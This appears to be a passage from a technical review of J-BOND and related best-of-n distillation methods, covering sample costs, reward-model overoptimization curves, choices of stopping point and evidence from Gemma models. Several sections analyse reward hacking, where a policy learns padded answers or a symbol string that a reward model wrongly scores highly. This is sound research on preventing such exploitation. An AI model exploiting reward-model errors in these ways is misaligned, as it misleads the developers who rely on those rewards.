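Both methods generated three responses per prompt, because the vBoN runs used J-BOND's crude reward with two reference samples. This makes the comparison fair in samples per step, but vBoN depends on accurate quantiles, which two reference samples can't provide. As shown earlier, the crude reward at n = 512 targets only the win rate of best-of-66. J-BOND's advantage could come from the moving anchor, from the forward KL, which the baseline lacked, or from a reward that suits n = 2 but not n = 512.

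Sessa and colleagues ran an experiment that would help separate these causes. Their test of β on the same model includes J-BOND with β = 1, which has the moving anchor and the crude reward but no forward KL. This run differs from the vBoN baseline mainly in its anchor and in the n it distils. They plot the two results in different figures and don't compare them.

With properly estimated quantiles, vBoN does well in the tests by Amini and colleagues. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and pooled the results of four fine-tuning methods at various settings. Half of the results with the best trade-off between win rate and KL came from vBoN. On summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, vBoN at n = 100 came closer to true best-of-n sampling than the other fine-tuning methods did. None of the methods used a moving anchor, so these results don't show whether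 iteration is better, but they suggest that the Gemma baseline understates what vBoN can do.

### "Minimal" and "prohibitively expensive"

Sessa and colleagues credit J-BOND with "minimal sample complexity", comparing its three responses per prompt with the 17 or more needed in their own earlier BOND runs. Yang and colleagues call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive". They object to iterative distillation in general because it collects several samples in each round, and they compare it with WIND, which needs two responses per prompt.

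WIND can work with two responses per prompt because its update needs only the probability that a response y beats a random response from the current policy. To estimate this, WIND draws a single opponent and records 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. Each label is very noisy, but a model trained on these labels with squared error learns their average, which is the probability the update needs. More opponents per prompt or more prompts would reduce the noise. SPPO, an earlier self-play method whose code Yang and colleagues built on for their experiments, instead draws K responses per prompt and averages the comparisons among them.

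The same method fails for log u because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. J-BOND avoids this problem by using a crude reward whose average can be estimated without bias from two anchor samples. WIND removes the logarithm, so it no longer has the exact best-of-n target.

"Prohibitively expensive" overstates the number of samples J-BOND needs. Going from three responses to two cuts generations by a third, and WIND may save further time elsewhere, since its reported run times are shorter. The phrase fits better for iterated distillation with 16 or more samples per prompt. The language-model experiments compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND that ran in three large rounds of 20,000 prompts each, so the timings do not directly measure the original algorithm, whose anchor moves at every step.

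### One fixed batch or fresh samples

Gui and colleagues propose BoNBoN, an alternative that needs fewer samples and collects them all before training. It draws n responses to each prompt from the reference policy and keeps the best and worst as a training pair. For their summarization task, with 14,764 prompts and n = 8, this requires about 118,000 generations.

Its loss has two parts. One is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. The other compares the best response with the worst, and asks by how much training should widen the gap between their log-probabilities. Gui and colleagues derive the exact answer for best-of-n, which on average is

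(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

The gap should widen by 1 nat at n = 2 and by about 18 nats at n = 8. The formula has no penalty strength to tune, though the developer still has to weight the two parts of the loss. The first part is necessary because the second constrains only the gap. On its own, the second part can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the worst one's falls further, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

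With a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters and n from 2 to 8, BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in response length. Versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with similar win rates nearly doubled the length. Amini and colleagues got less favourable results. In their sentiment test, BoNBoN accounted for 4% of the best points for win rate and 7% for average reward, and on summarization its performance dropped sharply at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's output more random. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on how far BoNBoN's results apply to other tasks.

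BoNBoN also looks unsuited to very large n. At n = 1,024 the formula sets a target gap of about 7,700 nats, while the hundred-token answer from the earlier example has a total log-probability of only −22. A developer could repeat BoNBoN from each improved model, but would need new samples every time.

Gui and colleagues ask whether methods that keep sampling during training have any real advantage over theirs. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to think they do, for DPO. In their analysis, how much a batch of comparisons reveals about the target policy depends on coverage, meaning how well the sampling policy represents the responses that matter under the target. Coverage stays the same when every batch comes from a fixed starting policy. When each batch comes from the latest policy, improving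 the policy also improves the next batch's coverage, which makes the next improvement easier.

The number of samples needed to reduce the error to ε grows as 1/ε² in the worst case when learning from a fixed starting policy, but only as log(1/ε) with on-policy DPO, as long as each batch exceeds a minimum size. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 2. Kim and colleagues also report experiments in which on-policy DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily with each iteration.

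These theorems do not cover J-BOND, because they concern a fixed target, preferences that follow a standard statistical model, and a simple class of policies. But coverage, as Kim and colleagues define it, is at worst the largest ratio between the target's probabilities and the sampler's. That ratio is at most 2 in every round for best-of-2 of the current anchor, but can reach 1,024 for best-of-1,024 of the reference policy. The theory thus gives some support to repeated small steps. Kim and colleagues also construct an alternative to fresh samples, a sampling scheme designed largely before training that converges in two rounds and doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage.

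### Comparisons at equal compute

Sessa et al., Amini et al., Gui et al. and Yang et al. do not compare iterated and direct distillation to the same effective n with the same total compute, which would test the saving directly. The comparison would have to count generation, scoring and gradient updates, and let the direct method store its reference samples. Based on the worked figures, n = 64 would be a sensible starting point, because the direct run is still feasible and repetition should already save almost three quarters of the generations.

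Research on on-policy distillation, a related method, has the same gap. In this method, a student model learns from its own responses while a fixed teacher scores every token. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) notes that earlier reports of the method's efficiency used processor hours, ratios of training steps or partial counts of arithmetic operations, so they did not settle how it compares with GRPO at equal compute. It also discusses a 50-fold ratio that counts only the distillation and leaves out the GRPO run that had already produced the desired model. The 34-fold figure for best-of-2 is also a partial count, because it covers only generations.

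## When compounding passes the peak of true reward

Repeated best-of-2 reaches a large effective n with little compute, but this helps only while higher-scoring answers are also better. In experiments with best-of-n sampling, true reward starts to fall at some n. Perfect rounds of best-of-2 produce the same distributions as best-of-n, so these experiments also indicate how many rounds a developer can run before answers get worse.

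### The best-of-n curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of them. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

true reward = d · (a − b · d), with d = √KL,

where zero is the reference policy's average. This is a parabola with its peak at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). It returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL.

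Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. They plot the fitted a and b (α and β in the paper) without listing the numbers. In the plots, b shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows, so a larger reward model can be optimised further before true reward falls. Policy size hardly mattered, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

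The rise with the square root of KL reflects how slowly the best of many draws improves. For normally distributed rewards, the best of n draws lies close to √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL is about log n − 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no policy can gain more than √(2 · KL) standard deviations of a normally distributed true reward. At the KL of best-of-1,024, this limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and selecting the best of 1,024 draws by true reward would gain about 3.25.

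Selecting with an imperfect proxy achieves only part of that gain. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection raises each in proportion to its variance. With equal variances, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and b, mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers padded well beyond the lengths it was trained on.

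The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and true reward on a single question can fall and then recover. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples, with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 samples it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. Few people would rate the pothole answer above the sponge, as the gold model did, so even the gold curve only approximates human judgement.

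### How the peak depends on preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but found no simple law for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues propose a law in which M comparisons allow a gain of at most about √log M, however far the policy moves. Under this law, the useful KL budget grows with log M.

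To test this, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and log M explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. When a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the peak grows very slowly than that it follows the square root. In the simplest form of the law, ten times as much data as their largest set would raise the peak by about 9%.

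Although the paper does not say so, the rule for the KL budget implies that each doubling of the preference data allows about one more round of J-BOND. Doubling the comparisons adds log 2 to the budget, and one more round of best-of-2 adds nearly the same amount to the KL. If the paper's lower bound is closer to the truth, each doubling allows only half a round. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would therefore allow between 4.5 and 9 more rounds.

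This conversion depends on the theory, because the published fits describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs. The experiments also used best-of-n and reweighted samples, without training a policy. The theoretical limit levels off beyond the budget, so it indicates where the gains end but not how fast the true reward then falls.

### From the peak to a number of rounds

To convert the parabola into rounds, suppose the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, a value chosen for illustration rather than measured from a particular reward model. The KL at the peak is then 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an effective n of about 1,400. The step counts in the table come from the anchor's ideal growth rate, derived earlier, and are not forecasts.

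| Rounds | Effective n | KL from the reference (nats) | Ideal steps at η = 0.02 | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 70 | 54% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | 175 | 86% |
| 10.5 | about 1,400 | 6.25 | about 370 | 100% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 9.40 | 525 | 95% |
| 21 | 2.1 million | 13.6 | 735 | 78% |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 19.8 | 1,050 | 39% |
| 37.5 | about 200 billion | 25.0 | about 1,310 | 0% |

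More than half of the gain comes from the first two rounds. Stopping after anywhere from 7 to nearly 15 rounds keeps at least 95% of the gain, so a developer needs only a rough idea of where the peak is.

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried corresponds to about 16 rounds. A parabola also falls without limit, whereas the policy can do no worse than always giving the answer the reward model scores highest, which has some finite quality. If that answer is the hundred-token example from earlier, the KL can never exceed about 22 nats. At 22 nats, the gain on the curve is still about a fifth of its peak, so the policy would never reach the last row.

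Real runs will probably take more steps to reach the peak than the table shows. In the earlier model of a lagging policy, the peak comes after about 880 steps if the policy closes 2% of the gap to its target at each step, and after about 4,300 if it closes 0.2%. A developer can therefore learn little from the number of steps alone about how close a run is to the peak.

### The argument that a long run passes the peak

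The case against leaving J-BOND to run rests on three premises:

1. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at some finite n and then falls.
2. Perfect rounds of best-of-2 give the best-of-n distribution, and n doubles each round.
3. The doubling has no stopping point of its own.

Together these premises imply that a long enough run passes the peak. The first is empirical and depends on the reward model. It fails, for instance, if the proxy's errors are pure noise of the kind described above. The second follows from the composition rule, and the third from the limit theorem for iterated best-of-n.

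At the same effective n, exact rounds of distillation give the same distribution of answers as best-of-n and therefore the same true reward, so the argument does not imply that iteration is worse.

Going too far takes much less compute with J-BOND than with best-of-N sampling. Moving from best-of-1,400 to best-of-2.1-million sampling requires about 1,500 times as many samples for every answer, so a developer is unlikely to do it by accident. In the ideal J-BOND run, the same change takes another 370 steps, which use about 140,000 generations in total, and the finished model is no slower.

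Sessa and colleagues list three difficulties in choosing n: overoptimization at large n, sensitivity to quantile errors, and the compute that sampling requires. They present iteration as a way to address all three. It solves the last two, but the developer still has to choose how much to optimize by deciding when to stop.

### When the rounds are inexact

Inexact training can also take the policy off the best-of-n path. With a fixed target, such as best-of-16 of the reference policy, further training can correct these errors. If the policy develops a habit that doesn't affect the reward, it moves away from the target and the loss pulls it back. In J-BOND, the anchor gradually develops the habit too, and the loss then stops penalizing it.

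Suppose 5% of reference answers have such a habit, and a systematic error raises its odds by 10% in every round. After twenty rounds, 26% of answers have it. The same error in a single distillation from the reference policy would raise the share to only 5.5%. Random errors would partly cancel out. If the accumulated changes produce answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, true reward can peak earlier than the best-of-n curve implies.

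For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, d · (a − b · log d), with its own values of a and b. They used PPO, and most runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise. This curve also falls more gently after its peak. If it also peaked at d = 2.5, 90% of the peak gain would remain at the KL of 21 perfect rounds, and none would remain at a KL of about 46.

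Exact iteration lies on the best-of-n curve by definition. J-BOND's gradient updates may add KL without increasing reward, which would stretch the curve towards the one for reinforcement learning. The BOND experiments leave the size of this effect unclear, because iteration added no extra KL on XSum but the choice of anchor affected the KL on Gemma 7B. J-BOND's KL rose linearly, as expected from exact compounding, whereas PPO's rose roughly with the square of the number of steps.

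The shape of the fitted curve does not clearly separate the two cases either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, measuring quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula had half the error of a parabola in KL, but a parabola in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the formula.

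Proxy reward may be a better guide than KL to how far a run has gone. Best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward than when they plotted it against KL. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on moving away from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty for moving away from the initial policy, though they could not explain why. J-BOND similarly penalizes moving away from its anchor, so it might have the same benefit, but the BOND paper does not test this.

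### Does a rank-based reward resist exploitation?

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward is harder to exploit than a raw score, because it ignores the reward's scale and mainly penalises bad answers. Ignoring the scale does protect against one kind of error. Suppose one in a million answers from the reference policy contains a string of symbols that makes the reward model wrongly score the answer at 50, while ordinary answers score between −1 and 3. Under the RLHF objective with λ = 1, the optimal policy almost always gives such an answer. Best-of-16 gives one only about 16 times in a million.

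However, this protection only ensures that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was originally, and J-BOND keeps raising n. After ten perfect rounds, the policy gives the faulty answer in about one in a thousand replies, and after twenty it does so in 65% of them.

The log-quantile reward's emphasis on avoiding bad answers also gives less protection once the anchor moves. Against a fixed reference policy, raising an answer from the 0.998 to the 0.999 quantile adds only 0.001 to the reward, so the policy gains little by exploiting errors near the top of the ranking. Against an anchor with an effective n of 512, the same change adds 0.51.

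Neither property helps when the reward model ranks the wrong answers highest. Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model ranks these answers perfectly. One reference answer in 1,000 is padded, with a true quality of 0.3, but the reward model ranks it above every ordinary answer. This reward model orders 99.9% of random answer pairs correctly. Best-of-n raises the average quality from 0.50 to 0.95 after five rounds. The average then falls to 0.55 after ten rounds and 0.30 after twenty, below the reference policy's 0.50.

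Existing experiments also count against a strong version of the conjecture. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, and its gold reward still falls at large n. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, PPO trained on raw scores had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n. This is only one setup, and PPO's result could reflect something other than the form of its reward, but the comparison provides no evidence that using only the ranking makes a reward model safer to optimise.

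Sessa and colleagues do not report a gold-reward curve for J-BOND. Their reward plots show scores from the reward model used in training (the proxy), which cannot reveal overoptimization. A direct test would be to score J-BOND and REINFORCE checkpoints with a gold reward model and compare them at equal proxy reward.

### Three iterations on Llama 3

Yang and colleagues provide some outside evidence on repeated training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations each with WIND, SPPO and a variant of J-BOND. Every iteration used 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, supplied the preferences. All three methods ran on 16 A100 GPUs with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

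Four benchmarks measured the results. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the right ending to a passage, and MMLU tests knowledge. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten.

| Method | Iteration | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1 | 75.44 | 79.80 | 65.65 | 8.03 |
| SPPO | 2 | 75.13 | 80.39 | 65.67 | 7.94 |
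| SPPO | 3 | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 1 | 76.12 | 77.70 | 65.73 | 7.86 |
| J-BOND variant | 2 | 75.74 | 77.47 | 65.85 | 7.85 |
| J-BOND variant | 3 | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 1 | 75.82 | 78.73 | 65.77 | 7.99 |
| WIND | 2 | 76.19 | 79.05 | 65.77 | 8.06 |
| WIND | 3 | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

The paper says that WIND improved steadily on the first three benchmarks, while SPPO and the J-BOND variant regressed. The table supports the claim about WIND better than the claim about the other two. The J-BOND variant fell slightly on HellaSwag, but it ended where it started on GSM8K and slightly higher on MMLU. SPPO improved on HellaSwag throughout.

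The declines for the J-BOND variant are small. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, so the drop from 7.86 to 7.78 could come from 13 of the 160 answers losing one point each. Most of the drop came in the second turn, whose average fell from 7.43 to 7.28. On HellaSwag, the score fell by 0.34 points, or about 34 questions in 10,000. The paper reports one run per method and no error bars. Its table also leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether the first iteration helped or hurt.

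Even a reliable decline would not show that the J-BOND variant had overoptimised PairRM. Showing that would require a curve in which PairRM's preference for the newer models keeps rising while their quality falls, and the paper reports none. Three perfect rounds of best-of-2 would also reach an effective n of only 8, far below the illustrative peak. A drop in mathematics or common-sense scores could instead come from forgetting, because the training prompts were general instructions.

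WIND's steadier results fit the idea that a pull towards a fixed reference helps, since its objective includes one and SPPO's does not. But the methods also estimate win rates differently. Yang and colleagues show run times only as a chart in seconds and report that WIND's main advantage was in generating data.

### Updating the reward model as well

J-BOND updates its anchor but keeps its reward model fixed. In iterated RLHF, the developer also collects new human comparisons from time to time and trains a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. They assume that a and b stay the same for every new reward model, and that the distances d covered in each stage add up. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages then adds

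b · d · log k

to the final true reward. Under these assumptions the peak also moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high, because every stage can reach its own peak.

Moving only the anchor does not bring this benefit, because it removes the penalty for the distance already covered but leaves the reward model's errors in place. The formula also doesn't carry over directly to J-BOND. Adding up distances suits PPO, where d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In J-BOND, KL grows in proportion to the number of steps, so d grows only with the square root of that number. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula and left experiments with several iterations to future work.

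The earlier example of padded answers suggests why new comparisons could help so much. A thousand comparisons between reference answers contain about two padded answers, too few to teach the reward model much. After ten perfect rounds, 64% of the policy's answers are padded, so a thousand comparisons between its answers contain about 1,280 padded ones, which would give human raters many chances to mark them down.

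The slow √log M growth that Aouad and colleagues found does not rule this out. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, and their experiments drew all training pairs from the fixed reference policy. They leave adaptive preference collection for later work.

The main cost of new reward models is human labelling. The doubling rule holds only for a fixed ranking, so each new reward model also needs its own budget, starting from the policy it was trained to score.

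### Choosing a stopping point

A developer can look for the peak before training, because best-of-n sampling follows the same path as perfect rounds of distillation. The developer draws several thousand answers from the reference policy for each prompt in a sample and ranks them by proxy reward. An independent judge then scores the winners at n = 4, 16, 64 and so on. A pool as large as the one Aouad and colleagues used covers up to 13 rounds. It takes about a million generations, roughly five times as many as a 500-step J-BOND run, but the developer can reuse the results for every run with the same reference policy and reward model.

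The result can serve as a budget in either KL or rounds, with the win rate used to track rounds for as long as it is informative. The effective n estimated from KL tends to be too high on long answers, so a KL budget tends to stop the run early. Because the peak is broad, stopping one or two rounds early loses little true reward.

This search could still place the peak too late, because inexact training can move the policy off the best-of-n path, so it makes sense to save checkpoints during training and have a judge compare them. If the peak gain is one standard deviation of the true reward, a few hundred prompts per checkpoint would usually be enough to detect a 22% loss. Detecting a 5% loss would take more than 3,000, but a loss that small hardly matters.

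The judge should share as little as possible with the reward model. A judge trained on the same comparisons may also prefer padded answers and choose a checkpoint past the peak. Gao and colleagues give correlated errors between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to real use. Human ratings of a few checkpoints are a useful check, although people can also rate answers highly that only look good.

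A penalty towards the fixed reference policy can stop the process automatically, but with the log-quantile reward and continuous rewards, it does so only when λ is above 1. The penalty may not produce better answers than stopping at the right time. In the PPO experiments, gold reward depended only on the KL a run had reached, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

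Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Aminian and colleagues found in theory and experiments that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. Used in each round of best-of-2, it would slow the compounding but not stop it. If the higher-scoring answer were chosen 75% of the time, the probability of the best answers would grow by a factor of 1.5 per round instead of 2. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n is also sensitive to the scale of the scores.

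Better reward models postpone the peak. WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024), which Sessa and colleagues describe as complementary to BOND, averages the weights of several reward models into one. Averaging can reduce errors that differ between the models, but not those they share. Ensembles, which combine the scores of separate reward models, have the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

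In the example with padded answers, suppose averaging improved the reward model enough to cut the number of wrongly top-ranked answers from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The peak would come 1.7 rounds later, at an effective n of about 119 instead of about 37, and the average quality there would rise from 0.95 to 0.98. After twenty rounds, average quality would still have fallen to 0.30.

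## What is documented about J-BOND on Gemma models

Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of open-weight language models. Sessa and colleagues ran controlled experiments with J-BOND on Gemma 2B and 7B, which allow a comparison with another method, and published most of the settings. In the July 2024 version of their paper, they also state that several models Google released were trained with J-BOND, but the developers disclosed almost nothing about how they ran the algorithm on those models.

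### The comparison with REINFORCE

In the main experiment, Sessa and colleagues used J-BOND to try to improve Gemma 7B as a conversational agent. The reference policy had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on conversational prompts, and a large existing reward model scored its answers to similar prompts. They ran J-BOND with η = 0.02, β = 0.5, a batch size of 128 prompts and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. They compared it with four REINFORCE runs that maximised the standard RLHF objective, with λ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND drew three samples per prompt, and REINFORCE drew two.

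REINFORCE's results depended heavily on λ. A larger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference but lowered its reward. J-BOND's reward kept rising through the run while its KL grew roughly linearly. When Sessa and colleagues plotted reward against KL, J-BOND had a better trade-off than all four REINFORCE runs.

In theory, REINFORCE should win this comparison. The policy that exactly maximises average proxy reward minus λ · KL has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL, since a policy with more reward at the same KL would score higher on the objective. Best-of-n maximises a different reward, the log quantile, so even a perfect J-BOND run could at most tie with a perfect REINFORCE run. J-BOND's lead therefore means that the REINFORCE runs fell short of what their own objective allows. (This argument is not in the BOND paper.)

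REINFORCE may have fallen short for several reasons. It used raw scores, whose scale varies between prompts, and may have picked up changes that increased KL without increasing reward. It may also have needed a different learning rate, and the paper gives only one for all the experiments. J-BOND differs from REINFORCE in its anchor, its rank-based reward, its forward-KL term and its number of samples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. A REINFORCE run with the same EMA anchor would have been useful. The ablations of η, γ and β vary parts of J-BOND, and the vBoN comparison tests it against another way of distilling best-of-n, so they don't fill this gap.

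J-BOND has a practical advantage for developers even if REINFORCE could have done better with more tuning. One J-BOND run passes through a range of trade-offs, whereas a developer using REINFORCE has to choose λ in advance and retrain to change it.

### Scores outside the reward model

The reward plots use the same reward model as the training, so the tests on other tasks matter more. Sessa and colleagues report scores on four benchmarks, all without worked examples in the prompt: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition problems) and BBH, or Big Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). The last column, which is not from the paper, gives an estimated standard error for each difference, based on the usual size of each test set (448, 1,319, 5,000 and 6,511 questions, respectively) and treating the two scores as independent.

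| Benchmark | REINFORCE | J-BOND | Difference | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.6 | 31.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| BBH | 53.3 | 54.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Only the GSM8K difference, about 116 more problems solved, is clearly larger than the noise. On GPQA, the 4.6-point gap is about 21 of 448 questions, and REINFORCE's 26.6% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The real errors could be smaller than the estimates, because two policies trained from the same model tend to get the same questions right. They could also be larger, because a second training run with a different random seed might score differently, and the paper reports one result per method and no error bars.

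The scores also come from the best of several checkpoints. Sessa and colleagues don't state how many checkpoints each method had, how they chose the best one, or whether a single checkpoint produced the whole row. Picking the best checkpoint inflates both rows, and it inflates one more than the other if that method had more checkpoints. If checkpoints differed only by random noise of 1.4 points on GSM8K, the best of ten would beat the best of three by about one point on average. That is far too little to explain a gap of 8.8 points, but about the size of the gaps on MATH and BBH.

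More seriously, the table omits the reference policy, the supervised model from which both methods started. Without its score, we can't tell whether J-BOND improved the model's arithmetic or REINFORCE damaged it and J-BOND left it intact. Published GSM8K scores for Gemma 7B don't settle this, because they are for the pretrained model and vary by more than five points, evidently because of how the test is run. The Gemma Team's report, *Gemma* (2024), lists 46.4% in one table and 50.9% in another, the latter from an evaluation by the company Hugging Face. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives 51.8% for the same model.

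In the side-by-side tests, Google's Gemini compared each policy's answers with those of three Mistral AI models. It graded each comparison in half-point steps from −1.5 ("much worse") to 1.5 ("much better").

| Opponent | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The largest margin, 0.03, is equivalent to raising the grade of one answer in 17 by a single half-point step. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts. If the difference between the two policies' grades had a standard deviation of 1 point per prompt, a margin of 0.03 would need about 4,400 prompts to reach two standard errors, and a margin of 0.01 would need 40,000. Gemini's grades might be biased towards a model from its own developer over one from Mistral AI, but that would raise both columns. A bias shared by Gemini and the reward model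 would be a bigger problem, because it could favour whichever policy had optimised that reward model harder.

Sessa and colleagues write that J-BOND "consistently and significantly" beats standard RLHF. "Consistently" is fair, since all seven comparisons favour J-BOND. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, that would happen one time in 128, but the comparisons are not independent, and the three side-by-side tests may even reuse the same answers. "Significantly" is accurate for GSM8K, but the side-by-side grades don't support it. A cautious reading is that the best J-BOND checkpoint was much better at school mathematics than the best REINFORCE checkpoint and probably no worse at anything else in the table. This is also evidence against severe overoptimization in the chosen checkpoint, but it doesn't show what happened in the checkpoints that weren't chosen.

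### The claim about released models

In the July 2024 version of their paper, Sessa and colleagues state that Google's open-weight releases include models trained with J-BOND. Their examples are CodeGemma 1.1, which specialises in programming, both sizes of Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), and both sizes of RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B), which replaces the usual transformer design with a more memory-efficient one. There may be others.

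The ICLR version omits this paragraph without giving a reason. Some plots were moved to an appendix for lack of space, so the paragraph may have been cut for the same reason. The omission does not retract the claim, and the people who made it were in a position to know, because Sessa, Dadashi and Hussenot are core contributors to *Gemma* and all three also co-wrote the RecurrentGemma report.

In the version of *Gemma* that covers Gemma 1.1, the Gemma Team writes that it trained the policy with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm", but doesn't name or describe the algorithm. This is consistent with the algorithm being J-BOND but doesn't confirm it, so that claim rests on the July 2024 paper.

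According to the same report, the team fitted a reward model to human raters' comparisons of pairs of answers. It used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Because such a reward model scores each answer separately, it can't represent cyclic preferences. To tune settings and limit reward hacking, the team also had a more capable model compare the policy's answers with those of baseline models. J-BOND has no stopping point of its own, so it needs an outside check of this kind, but the report doesn't state whether the team used these comparisons to decide when to stop.

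### Gemma 1.1 compared with Gemma 1.0

Sessa and colleagues cite human ratings as evidence of "competitive performance". In these ratings, Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct on both safety and instruction following. The *Gemma* paper reports these results alongside those from the same test of Gemma 1.0. Ties count as half a win, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Win rate against Mistral 7B v0.2 | Gemma 1.0 | Gemma 1.1 |
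|---|---|---|
| 7B, instruction following | 51.7% (49.6–53.8) | 61.2% (59.3–63.0) |
| 7B, safety | 58.0% (55.9–60.1) | 63.5% (60.7–66.1) |
| 2B, instruction following | 41.6% (39.5–43.7) | 45.0% (43.1–46.9) |
| 2B, safety | 56.5% (54.4–58.6) | 60.1% (57.3–62.8) |

Every win rate rose, although the 2B model still lost to its much larger opponent on instruction following. The intervals look too narrow, probably because the team collected several ratings per prompt and treated them as independent. The safety test had about 400 prompts, so with one rating per prompt the 7B model's interval would be about 63.5% ± 4 points, not ± 2.7. Only the 7B model's 9.5-point gain in instruction following would then clearly exceed the noise.

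Results on automatic safety tests were more mixed. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Between the two versions, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.1% on questions where the text doesn't contain the answer, but rose from 72.0% to 85.1% where it does. The newer version may be more likely to give a definite answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 2B model improved from 31.8% to 44.2% and the 7B model barely changed.

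Comparing versions 1.0 and 1.1 doesn't isolate the effect of J-BOND, because the report doesn't list what else changed between them. New preference data, a better reward model or different prompts could each have raised the win rates. The comparison with Mistral is even less informative about the algorithm, because the two companies' models also differ in pretraining.

### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

The documentation is less specific for Gemma 2. *Gemma 2* reports using "a similar RLHF algorithm as Gemma 1.1" and does not mention BOND in its text or reference list. Together with the July 2024 claim about Gemma 1.1, this suggests an algorithm related to J-BOND, but "similar" could mean anything from a new learning rate to a different loss.

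The team switched to a reward model that was an order of magnitude larger than the policy and put more weight on conversations with several turns. Gao and colleagues' experiments give a reason to expect the larger size to help, since larger reward models could be optimised further before the true reward fell. The team also averaged models from runs with different settings, citing the paper that introduced WARP.

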